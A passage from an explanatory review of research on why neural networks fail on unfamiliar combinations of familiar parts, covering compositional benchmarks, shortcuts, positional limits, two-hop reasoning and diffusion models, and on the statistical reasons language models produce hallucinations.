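If a lack of variety causes these failures, adding variety should reduce them. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) tests this on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. In COGS, one of the datasets it uses, the task is to translate English sentences into logical formulas.

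COGS tests two kinds of novelty. The first is a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of a sentence in training but the object in the test. The second is a familiar phrase structure in a new position. The training data contains sentences such as "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the object includes a prepositional phrase, and the test contains "The pizza in the oven burned", where the subject includes one. Earlier studies found that small transformers did well on words in new roles and badly on structures in new positions. Several researchers concluded that transformers are inherently poor at handling new structures.

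Moisio and colleagues suspected that the data was the problem instead. COGS has many different words but only a few ways of building a phrase. They added natural variety, such as adjectives, plurals and verb tenses, and found that more ways of building noun phrases helped models with the moved structures. They also generated over a hundred versions of SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model turns commands such as "run and turn around right" into sequences of actions. Success was related equally strongly to the number of different words and the number of different structures in training.

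Researchers disagree about how much the training data must include before a failure counts against the model. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training data includes each operation with every kind of input it will be applied to in the test. The moved-phrase test doesn't meet that standard, because the training data never includes the longer phrase as a subject. Moisio and colleagues think the standard is too strict. Their results suggest that a model can learn the moved structure from more varied sentences that still don't contain it, which would make the test reasonable.

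Experiments with more possible tasks have also had more hopeful results than DataAlchemy. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) uses parity problems. A string of $D$ zeros and ones has $T$ secret positions, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Each choice of secret positions is a different task, so the number of tasks grows roughly as $D^T$. A transformer that wrote out its steps generalized reasonably well to unseen tasks after training on a number of tasks proportional to only $D\log D$. With $D$ fixed at 15, its accuracy on unseen tasks stayed about the same as $T$ grew, even though each added position multiplied the number of tasks by around 15.

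### Skills learned separately

Pretrained models were trained on far more varied data than any of these small models, and developers often train them further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Results are mixed on whether this teaches a model to combine skills.

*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, but never on problems that required both skills at once. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but almost always failed on problems that required combining them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better results for writing programs that simulate bouncing objects. After training on separate features, such as a rotating box and a moving box, a model wrote fully correct programs for 60–70% of the problems that combined them. Its success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds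 of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

The paper on the bouncing-object experiments suggests that the difference comes from the nature of the task. Merging two pieces of a simulation mostly means fitting modules together, while combining two mathematical skills may require a new line of reasoning. If so, no single figure can describe how well models handle new combinations.

Whether a model has practised combining parts also matters. *Select and Improve* (2026) used modular arithmetic problems in which the result of one part feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning made models substantially better at problems with three to five parts if they had already seen worked examples with two. Models that hadn't seen those examples didn't improve at all, although they could do the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which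 reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. This is a reason for developers to include complete multi-step problems in the training data, even though single skills are easier to supervise.

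The most favourable result comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers, which the models learned to solve almost perfectly. With six numbers, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on about 40% of puzzles. In another test, the researchers removed every puzzle based on the pattern A/B+C from the training set, including longer versions, and the model still recovered these patterns. But formulas of that shape are common on the web, so the pattern was missing only from the last stage of training.

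### Programs at a measured distance

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured how far a problem lies from the training data, which none of these experiments did. They studied program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification. They enumerated about 7 million programs, each a formula in one variable $x$ built from up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. In each problem, a small transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that reproduces them all.

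They measured two kinds of distance. For distance in structure, they split each formula's tree of operations into small overlapping pieces, counted the pieces and compressed the counts into 32 numbers. For distance in behaviour, they calculated the formula's outputs at fixed points, rescaled them so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and again compressed the result into 32 numbers. If $\phi(p)$ is the list of numbers for program $p$, the distance between two programs is the ordinary straight-line distance between their lists:

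$$d(p,q)=\lVert\phi(p)-\phi(q)\rVert_2$$

For each kind of distance, Voigt and colleagues then drew a boundary around the centre of the collection that enclosed 80% of the programs. They trained the model only on programs inside the boundary and tested it on unseen programs from both sides. The table gives the share of problems the model solved with one attempt.

| What is new outside the boundary | Solved inside | Solved outside |
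|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the shape of the curve) | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure (the arrangement of operations) | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The model solved no fewer problems when the behaviour was new, but when the structure was new it failed about 30% of the problems it would otherwise have solved. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the collapse in DataAlchemy. However, the training sets were very different, with a million distinct programs for this model and at most three combinations of operations in DataAlchemy.

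The paper also reports a larger drop, of more than 55%, in a supplementary test. For this test, the researchers kept only the shortest formula for each behaviour, so the model no longer saw different ways of writing the same function. It then solved 0.4% of problems inside the structural boundary and 0.2% outside. With ten attempts, it solved 3.7% and 1.6%, so the relative drop isn't just an artifact of very low scores. But results from a model that solves so few familiar problems are weak evidence about capable models. The researchers attribute the low scores to the missing alternatives, but they had also cut the training set from a million programs to 100,000.

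Programs outside the structural boundary might also be inherently harder, but Voigt and colleagues' other main experiment offers some evidence against this. They trained three models, each on a different sample of the same collection of programs. One sample was spread evenly over structures, one was spread evenly over behaviours, and a "diverse" one gave equal weight to every distinct function. They then tested each model on unseen programs sampled in each of the three ways.

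| Training sample | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Spread over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Spread over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model with diverse training did as well on the structure test, with its many unusual arrangements, as on its own test. Unusual structures therefore don't seem much harder once training covers them. A change in frequencies can also lower scores sharply. The model in the middle row had the best score in the table on its own kind of test, but its score fell by about two thirds on the others, even though its training could draw on every part of the collection.

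More computing power helped, though again only log-linearly. The gap between familiar and new structures widened as the models grew. Allowing ten attempts didn't close it either, with 41.6% solved inside the boundary and 30.5% outside. The models had only two to eight layers, so these trends may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Voigt and colleagues also didn't test models that reason before they write a program, and they acknowledge that one-variable formulas leave out most of what makes real software difficult.

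Few of the models' failures were invalid formulas, which appeared in about 20 to 26 of the 1,000 problems in each test. Many of the wrong formulas produced curves that closely followed the target.

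## Why do models fail on structures they have not seen?

A model that makes no training errors may still have learned a shortcut instead of the general rule, as the DataAlchemy models may have done. Other failures come from how a network handles long problems, long texts, and facts stored in different parts of its weights.

### Shortcuts that fit the training data

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is often predictable from their first digits. A model can therefore use shortcuts to get the first and last digits right without working out the whole product. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) predicted these shortcuts from the task and found that OpenAI's models of the time had learned them.

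Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, even when it was trained on fully worked solutions. To find out why, the researchers drew each solution as a graph that links every intermediate result to the numbers it came from, then counted how often the whole calculation behind each result had appeared in training. These calculations had appeared more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. The researchers conclude that models match fragments of familiar calculations instead of following the procedure.

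That evidence is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier. Another result is harder to explain away. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers came after written steps with at least one error. The steps as written can hardly have produced those answers. (These models are old. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right in 2023.)

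A shortcut can also make a model fail on very easy problems while it solves harder ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data contained a million random boards, each followed by the moves a program used to solve it. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards but failed on a board that was one move from solved. On an already solved board, it played several moves and then tried an impossible one. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

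Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no such starting boards. But every training solution passed through a board one move from solved, so the model was trained on the right final move a million times, always after a long run of other moves. It may have learned to tie each stage of the solution to the number of moves already written, which works for every well-scrambled board. This is only a guess, but training on solutions that start partway through would test it.

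Large models make similar mistakes. The ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played unfamiliar video games from its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without instructions. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for known ones such as Tetris and Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Newer models score far higher on this benchmark, so the mistake may be less common now.

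### Errors that add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. It then completes $n$ steps without an error with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A model could therefore fail on long problems even if every step is familiar.

The obvious objection is that a model can notice an error and correct it. One of the theorems in *Faith and Fate* allows for this. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a correct state becomes wrong at the next step, $c$ the largest chance that a wrong state becomes correct again, and $s_n$ the chance of being correct after $n$ steps. Then

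$$s_n\le(1-\epsilon)\,s_{n-1}+c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

As $n$ grows, this limit on success approaches $c/(c+\epsilon)$. The table shows the highest success rates it allows when $\epsilon$ is 1%.

| Chance of recovery at each step | Success after 100 steps | Success in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

So the theorem's conclusion depends on how often the model recovers from errors. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is much rarer than error, because they count only cases where a wrong intermediate result leads to the right one by chance. That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes out a procedure once and never checks it. A model that checks and redoes its work can recover more often, and the theorem doesn't imply that it must fail. But checking helps only if the model detects the error, and a model as confident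 as Bhatia's gives little sign that anything is wrong.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. If 1% of steps are wrong but all the errors fall in the same 1% of problems, the model still solves 99% of problems, however long they are. The error rate depends on the problem too. Bhatia's model failed on only two of 3,000 random boards. Since most of these boards take at least 30 moves, it made at most about one fatal error per 45,000 moves. On the solved board, the same model went wrong immediately. Accumulating error can explain why long problems are harder than short ones, but it can't explain this immediate failure.

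### Positions beyond the training range

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which let the calculation at one token use information from other tokens. A head weights each token by comparing vectors. This comparison does not account for word order, so developers add a code for each token's position.

The simplest way to encode position is a table with one learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. If no training text is longer than 500 tokens, the vector for position 501 is never trained. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles that grow with position. The comparison depends on the distance between tokens and can be computed at any distance, but distances longer than those in training produce combinations of angles that the model never learned to handle. Longer texts can also dilute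 attention. An attention head's weights always sum to 1, so thousands of extra tokens may leave less weight for the one that matters.

Addition shows how a method that works for sums of one length can fail on longer ones. In "12345+67890", digits with the same place value are six characters apart. In a sum of two seven-digit numbers, they are eight apart. An attention head that learned to find the matching digit by looking six characters back will pick the wrong character in the longer sum, even though adding each pair of digits is no harder.

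Unfamiliar positions can't explain every failure on new lengths, though. The DataAlchemy model trained on four-letter strings also failed on shorter strings, which have no positions beyond the training range.

### Two facts in one pass

A model that has learned two facts may still be unable to combine them without writing down an intermediate step. For example, it may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but fail to answer "When was Barack's wife born?" unless it first writes Michelle's name. Researchers call a question that requires combining two facts in this way a two-hop question.

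*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, with 20 random facts about each. The training data included all 40,000 facts and many two-hop questions built from only 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it answered at most 9.2% of the new two-hop questions correctly, even when other questions had used the same facts. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly, a late improvement known as grokking. On questions built from the other 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

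To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's internal values with values from runs on slightly different questions and recorded which replacements changed the answer. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle) and the upper layers look up the second (Michelle was born in 1964), so each half of the network needs its own copy of the facts. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if some training question used it as the second hop. A fact that appeared only on its own is available in the lower layers, but the calculation has already passed those layers by the time the model reaches "Michelle".

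A second experiment supports this account. The model correctly identified which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute, such as age, even when it had learned the facts only individually. It can retrieve both ages at once in the lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of those facts. As before, this required very long training.

If the problem is where facts are stored, making layers share weights should help, and in a further test it improved results on the held-back facts. Writing out the intermediate answer should help too, because "Michelle" then becomes a new input token that passes through the lower layers again. This is one reason a chain of thought can make a new combination manageable, as in the earlier example of translating from English to German by way of French. Studies of large language models found the same gap and reported that it didn't shrink as models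 got larger. But those studies predate current models, and a web corpus combines well-known facts in far more ways than this invented world does.

### What makes a model learn the rule

Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much each solution has to store. In their first experiment, a model that memorizes everything has to store the 40,000 facts and about 270,000 two-hop answers. A model that looks up one fact after the other has to store at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The model memorizes first, but training slowly favours the smaller solution, partly because of weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Consistent with this explanation, the improvement came sooner with stronger weight decay and with more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting its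 training data. Adding more entities with the same number of questions per fact did not make the improvement come sooner.

Longer training alone doesn't guarantee that a model will get better at unfamiliar problems. Dziri and colleagues spent $50,000 to keep training GPT-3 on multiplication long after its accuracy on familiar problem sizes had levelled off, but it got no better at larger problems.

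Variety also helped a model learn a general rule in a simpler task, continuing repeated text. If a text contains A B C and later A B, the next token is probably C. An induction head is an attention head that makes this prediction by finding the earlier B and using the token after it. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so C is marked as following B. The induction head in the second layer then matches the current B with that mark. Because the method only compares tokens, it works even for strings the model has never seen.

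Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences of 64 tokens in which a run of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. They tested it on runs of 25 tokens with different token frequencies. At first, the model learned only which tokens were common. Around step 2,000, its errors suddenly dropped on both familiar and changed sequences, and the weights of the two layers aligned. A one-layer model never learned to copy. The two-layer model also failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps when the repeated runs came from a pool of fewer than 740, which it could memorize instead.

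Song and colleagues then switched off induction heads in pretrained language models. In one task, the models sorted objects into sports, plants and animals after seeing a few examples. Switching off 50 induction heads had little effect on accuracy when the labels were ordinary words. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, switching off those heads reduced accuracy much more than switching off 50 random heads did. The researchers suggest that the models can rely on memorized facts for ordinary prompts but need induction heads for unfamiliar ones. The heads also matter for written reasoning, perhaps because each step copies results from earlier ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, switching off 250 induction heads reduced Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 59% to 1%, while switching off 250 random heads reduced it to 50%.

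In these experiments, more variety meant more cases that a memorized answer couldn't cover. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether models would learn a rule even when a shortcut always gave the right answer in training. Each prompt gave one example of a pattern and the start of another. The prompts used arbitrary tokens, but the same patterns can be shown with words. After "cat dog cat, sun moon", the answer is "sun" (ABA). After "cat dog dog, sun moon", it is "moon" (ABB).

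In the most biased training sets, half the tokens appeared only in the A role and half only in the B role. A model could then ignore the relation between the tokens, because the pattern was always ABA if the third token belonged to the A group. For the test, the researchers swapped the groups, so this shortcut always gave the wrong answer while the real rule still worked.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fully biased data failed the reversed test, although they did almost perfectly on new prompts with the usual roles. Models with a larger vocabulary passed it at every level of bias, so they had learned the rule even when nothing in their training data contradicted the shortcut. This is probably because the shortcut requires storing the role of every token, which takes more room as the vocabulary grows, while the rule of comparing the third token with the first two works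 the same way for any number of tokens.

Li and Webb also checked for the rule inside the models. They took the average difference between a model's internal values for the two patterns, added it to the values for a new prompt, and measured how often the model switched to the answer the other pattern required. Frequent switching means the model represents the pattern separately from the particular tokens. With 100 tokens and two patterns, answers switched 5% of the time when the models first became accurate. With ten patterns, they switched 95% of the time.

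Models with small vocabularies also switched to the general method after much longer training, even without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause of late improvements. A model with about half a million weights, instead of 86 million, went straight to the general method on a vocabulary of 50 tokens. This fits the storage explanation, since the smaller model had less room for memorized associations.

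A plain network without attention gave similar results, so attention wasn't necessary for learning this rule. But architecture did matter in other experiments. Song and colleagues' one-layer model couldn't learn to copy at all, and the two-hop model failed because it had no way to share facts between layers. The prompts in Li and Webb's main task were also only five tokens long, so their results don't show whether such rules hold on longer inputs.

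More data doesn't help if it lacks the relevant kind of variety. Bhatia's million boards were nearly all different, but almost every one was well scrambled, so the model could do well in training with a method that worked only on scrambled boards.

### New images from old patches

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. At each step, it estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. For a finite set of training images $x_i$, the exact score of a noisy image $x$ is

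$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i W_i(x)\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i-x\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise, and $W_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of training image $x_i$. Each training image pulls the noisy image towards itself, and the most similar one pulls hardest. Its pull strengthens as the noisy image approaches it, until a single training image determines the result. A diffusion model that learned the exact score could therefore only reproduce its training data.

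Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why real models produce new images. They study convolutional networks, which update each pixel based mainly on nearby pixels and apply the same calculation everywhere in the image. In their theory, the network compares the patch around each pixel, rather than the whole image, with patches from the training images. Different parts of the image can then move towards patches from different training images, and a patch from one corner can end up in another.

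The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A model that follows the exact score can produce only those two images. If each pixel responds only to the three-by-three patch around it, the model can produce any pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formulas and to trained networks, then compared the results on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. The median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the network and the dataset. However, Kamb and Ganguli had to set the patch size at each stage to match the networks.

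That patch size explains some familiar errors in generated pictures. The patches shrink as the noise disappears, to less than about five pixels across in the late stages. Distant parts of a picture can then each develop into a trouser leg, even if the picture already has two. Both the theory and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, although every patch looked right. The theory therefore predicts that these models will do well on texture and badly on anything that depends on the whole image, such as counts and symmetry.

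Attention weakens this limitation because it connects distant parts of an image. The same formulas predicted the output of a network with attention less accurately, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.77, but assuming that the network memorizes whole images gave only 0.48. In many cases the formulas predicted a patchwork but the network produced a recognizable object, and Kamb and Ganguli don't yet have a theory of how it does this. They also tested only small images made without text prompts, so their results can't explain why commercial generators draw clocks at 10:10 when the prompt asks for another time.

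## Why do models make things up instead of saying "I don't know"?

A language model's next-token probabilities add up to 1 for any prompt, so it produces an answer even when the prompt is unfamiliar. No step in this process checks whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

A made-up answer is usually fluent because the form of an answer is much easier to learn than its content. In training texts, a date very often follows "was born on", so a model can put nearly all its probability on dates even when the person is new to it. Hardly any texts continue with "I have no idea", since people who don't know someone's birthday seldom write about it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three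 different dates, all wrong.

Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace them to a difference between predicting text and producing it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, because "sandwich" is a likely next word. But if the same model writes a whole sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why, the sentence is almost certainly false, even though every word was a sensible prediction.

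### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to a body of text must write false statements if it can't tell them from true ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. The inequality is

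$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a false statement, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

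The proof covers two kinds of misjudgment, accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one. A model that accepts a false statement gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, so the model writes that statement at least that often. If the model rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and $\delta$ is small, about 30% of its own text must also fall below this threshold. At most $|\mathcal V|$ of the statements below the threshold are true, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so nearly all of that text is false. The factor of 2 appears because half the test consists of true statements and half of false ones.

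The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the model rejects them all. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ one half. Nothing lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is then $2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac1{364}$, or 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

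The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If the model gave the statements above the threshold a total probability of 40% and the training distribution gave them 50%, raising their probabilities would lower the training loss, and a flexible enough model would learn to do so. This fits OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so.

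The argument applies only to models that fit the training distribution well, but they need not be transformers or predict one token at a time. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that copies out random training documents if those documents are all true, but both have a large $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

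### Facts that appear only once

A base model's minimum error rate depends on how many facts its training data lacks. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing using the singleton rate, which is the number of questions the training data answers exactly once divided by the total number of training statements.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them are about people mentioned only once. The singleton rate is then 20%, and the model should get roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong if the questions cover famous and obscure people in the same proportions as the training data.

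The model could memorize the birthdays of people mentioned only once in the data, but the number of such people helps estimate how often new questions will be about people missing from it. If we remove each of the 1,000 statements in turn and treat it as a new question, in 200 cases the other 999 statements don't mention the person. About 20% of further questions should therefore be about someone new, and the model can only guess the answers. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet observed the missing mass.

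The exact theorem has several corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\delta-\frac{2}{w}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $w$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions (364 for birthdays) and $N$ is the number of training statements. With 1,000 statements, the last term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an estimate. If the singleton rate stayed at 20% and the model were perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed error rate would be about 8% with a million statements and 18% with 100 million.

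Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about the singleton rate. The model in their proof reproduces every fact in its training data and guesses only about the rest. Real models can do much worse than this minimum because they also fail on facts that occur several times in their training data. BLOOM-176B, for example, failed on most questions with around ten relevant documents.

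Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result, without prompts or abstention. They point out that it doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Posts about what somebody had for lunch may well appear only once, so a calibrated model would invent many of them. Academic references usually appear in several places, such as indexes and authors' web pages, so the theory gives no reason to expect models to invent them. Yet Smith and colleagues found that language models do invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

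The theorem's central assumption is that no pattern links the facts, so the answer to one question gives no clue to another. Many real facts do follow patterns. A model can often infer someone's native language from their birthplace, and it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison. For such facts, the singleton rate overstates how much a model must get wrong. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but false training text would only add to the errors. The theorem allows "I don't know" as a valid answer, but a model that gives this answer much more often than it appears in the training text has a large $\delta$, so the bound allows it to make few errors or none.

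Some errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence is too far back. It will be wrong at least half the time on such a pair of sentences, however much text it learns from.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as the training text mentions, so a model can hallucinate without any shift in distribution. The people it has to guess about are in the long tail, and are missing from the training data only because that data is finite. If users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate should be higher still.

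### New statements and false ones

The theorem covers only calibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration helps avoid hallucination only if the model also stops producing new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it assigns to statements absent from its training data.

In their setting, all training statements are true, so any false statement must be new. The converse needs two assumptions: true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and the training data gives no clue as to which unseen statements are true. Then, with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$,

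$$g(H)\;\ge\;g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\alpha\,|U|}\right)$$

Here $g(U)$ is the innovation rate, $g(H)$ is the probability that the model produces a false statement, $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen ones. If there are 1,000 times as many unseen statements as true ones, then with 95% probability at least 98% of the model's innovation is false. Being selective doesn't help. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it puts all of it on one, it has no basis for choosing the right one. The argument doesn't depend on calibration, and more training data doesn't help if the innovation rate stays the same.

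This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the data offers no clues. That assumption rules out inference, which is how a model could produce new statements that are true. The definition also counts a reworded fact as new, and Merrill and colleagues found that almost any run of ten tokens in newly written text is missing from a large corpus. A current model's innovation rate would therefore be close to 100%, although much of what it writes is true. To account for rewording, Das and Srivastava propose counting a statement as new only if its meaning, as measured by another model, differs enough from that of every training statement.

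Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In a dataset of invented biographies, the innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal, as one would expect when the facts are random. In a second dataset, of about 2,350 customer reviews, the two rates stayed close as the researchers varied how many preceding words the models used. But the judges, one human and four language models, checked only whether each text could pass as a review, not whether it was true. The researchers acknowledge that the relation may not hold for modern language models.

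Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link with singletons directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from only the previous one, on sets of 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory allows for this slower rise because the models also became less calibrated.

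The researchers then made models less calibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model from Google, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times each in the last third of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, although the singleton rate stayed the same. The repetition made the model more confident about some facts, so it wrote doubtful ones less often.

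This fits the theory, but repeating examples is far from a reliable remedy. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made no difference in any model. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts whenever it writes freely. That would reduce its false statements without necessarily making it more useful.

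### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

A developer could use post-training to teach a model to abstain, but the examples have to match what that model has already learned. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When they gave the correct answer to every question, the model produced more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them regardless of familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

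Kang and colleagues explain made-up answers as blind guesses. When a model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar question during fine-tuning, it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions get. In a multiple-choice test, they made B or C the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question. On new unfamiliar questions, the model then split its probability about equally between B and C. Similarly, if the unfamiliar questions in post-training all have specific, confident answers, the model learns to answer that way whenever it doesn't know.

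Training on unknown facts can also damage a model's recall of known ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already recall. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly in many attempts with ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

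The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all and got worse at other questions. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on facts the model had originally recalled every time fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. The harm also spread to other kinds of question, so a model trained on the locations of unknown places could become worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without knowledge.

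In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They first reproduced the effect on newer open models. In Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

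To find the cause, the researchers taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million new facts about realistic names, but by at most 4 points after a million about random identifiers.

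| Names of the invented places | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|
| Assembled from real names | 10.3 points |
| One piece random | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces random | 3.8 points |
| Entirely random | 2.1 points |

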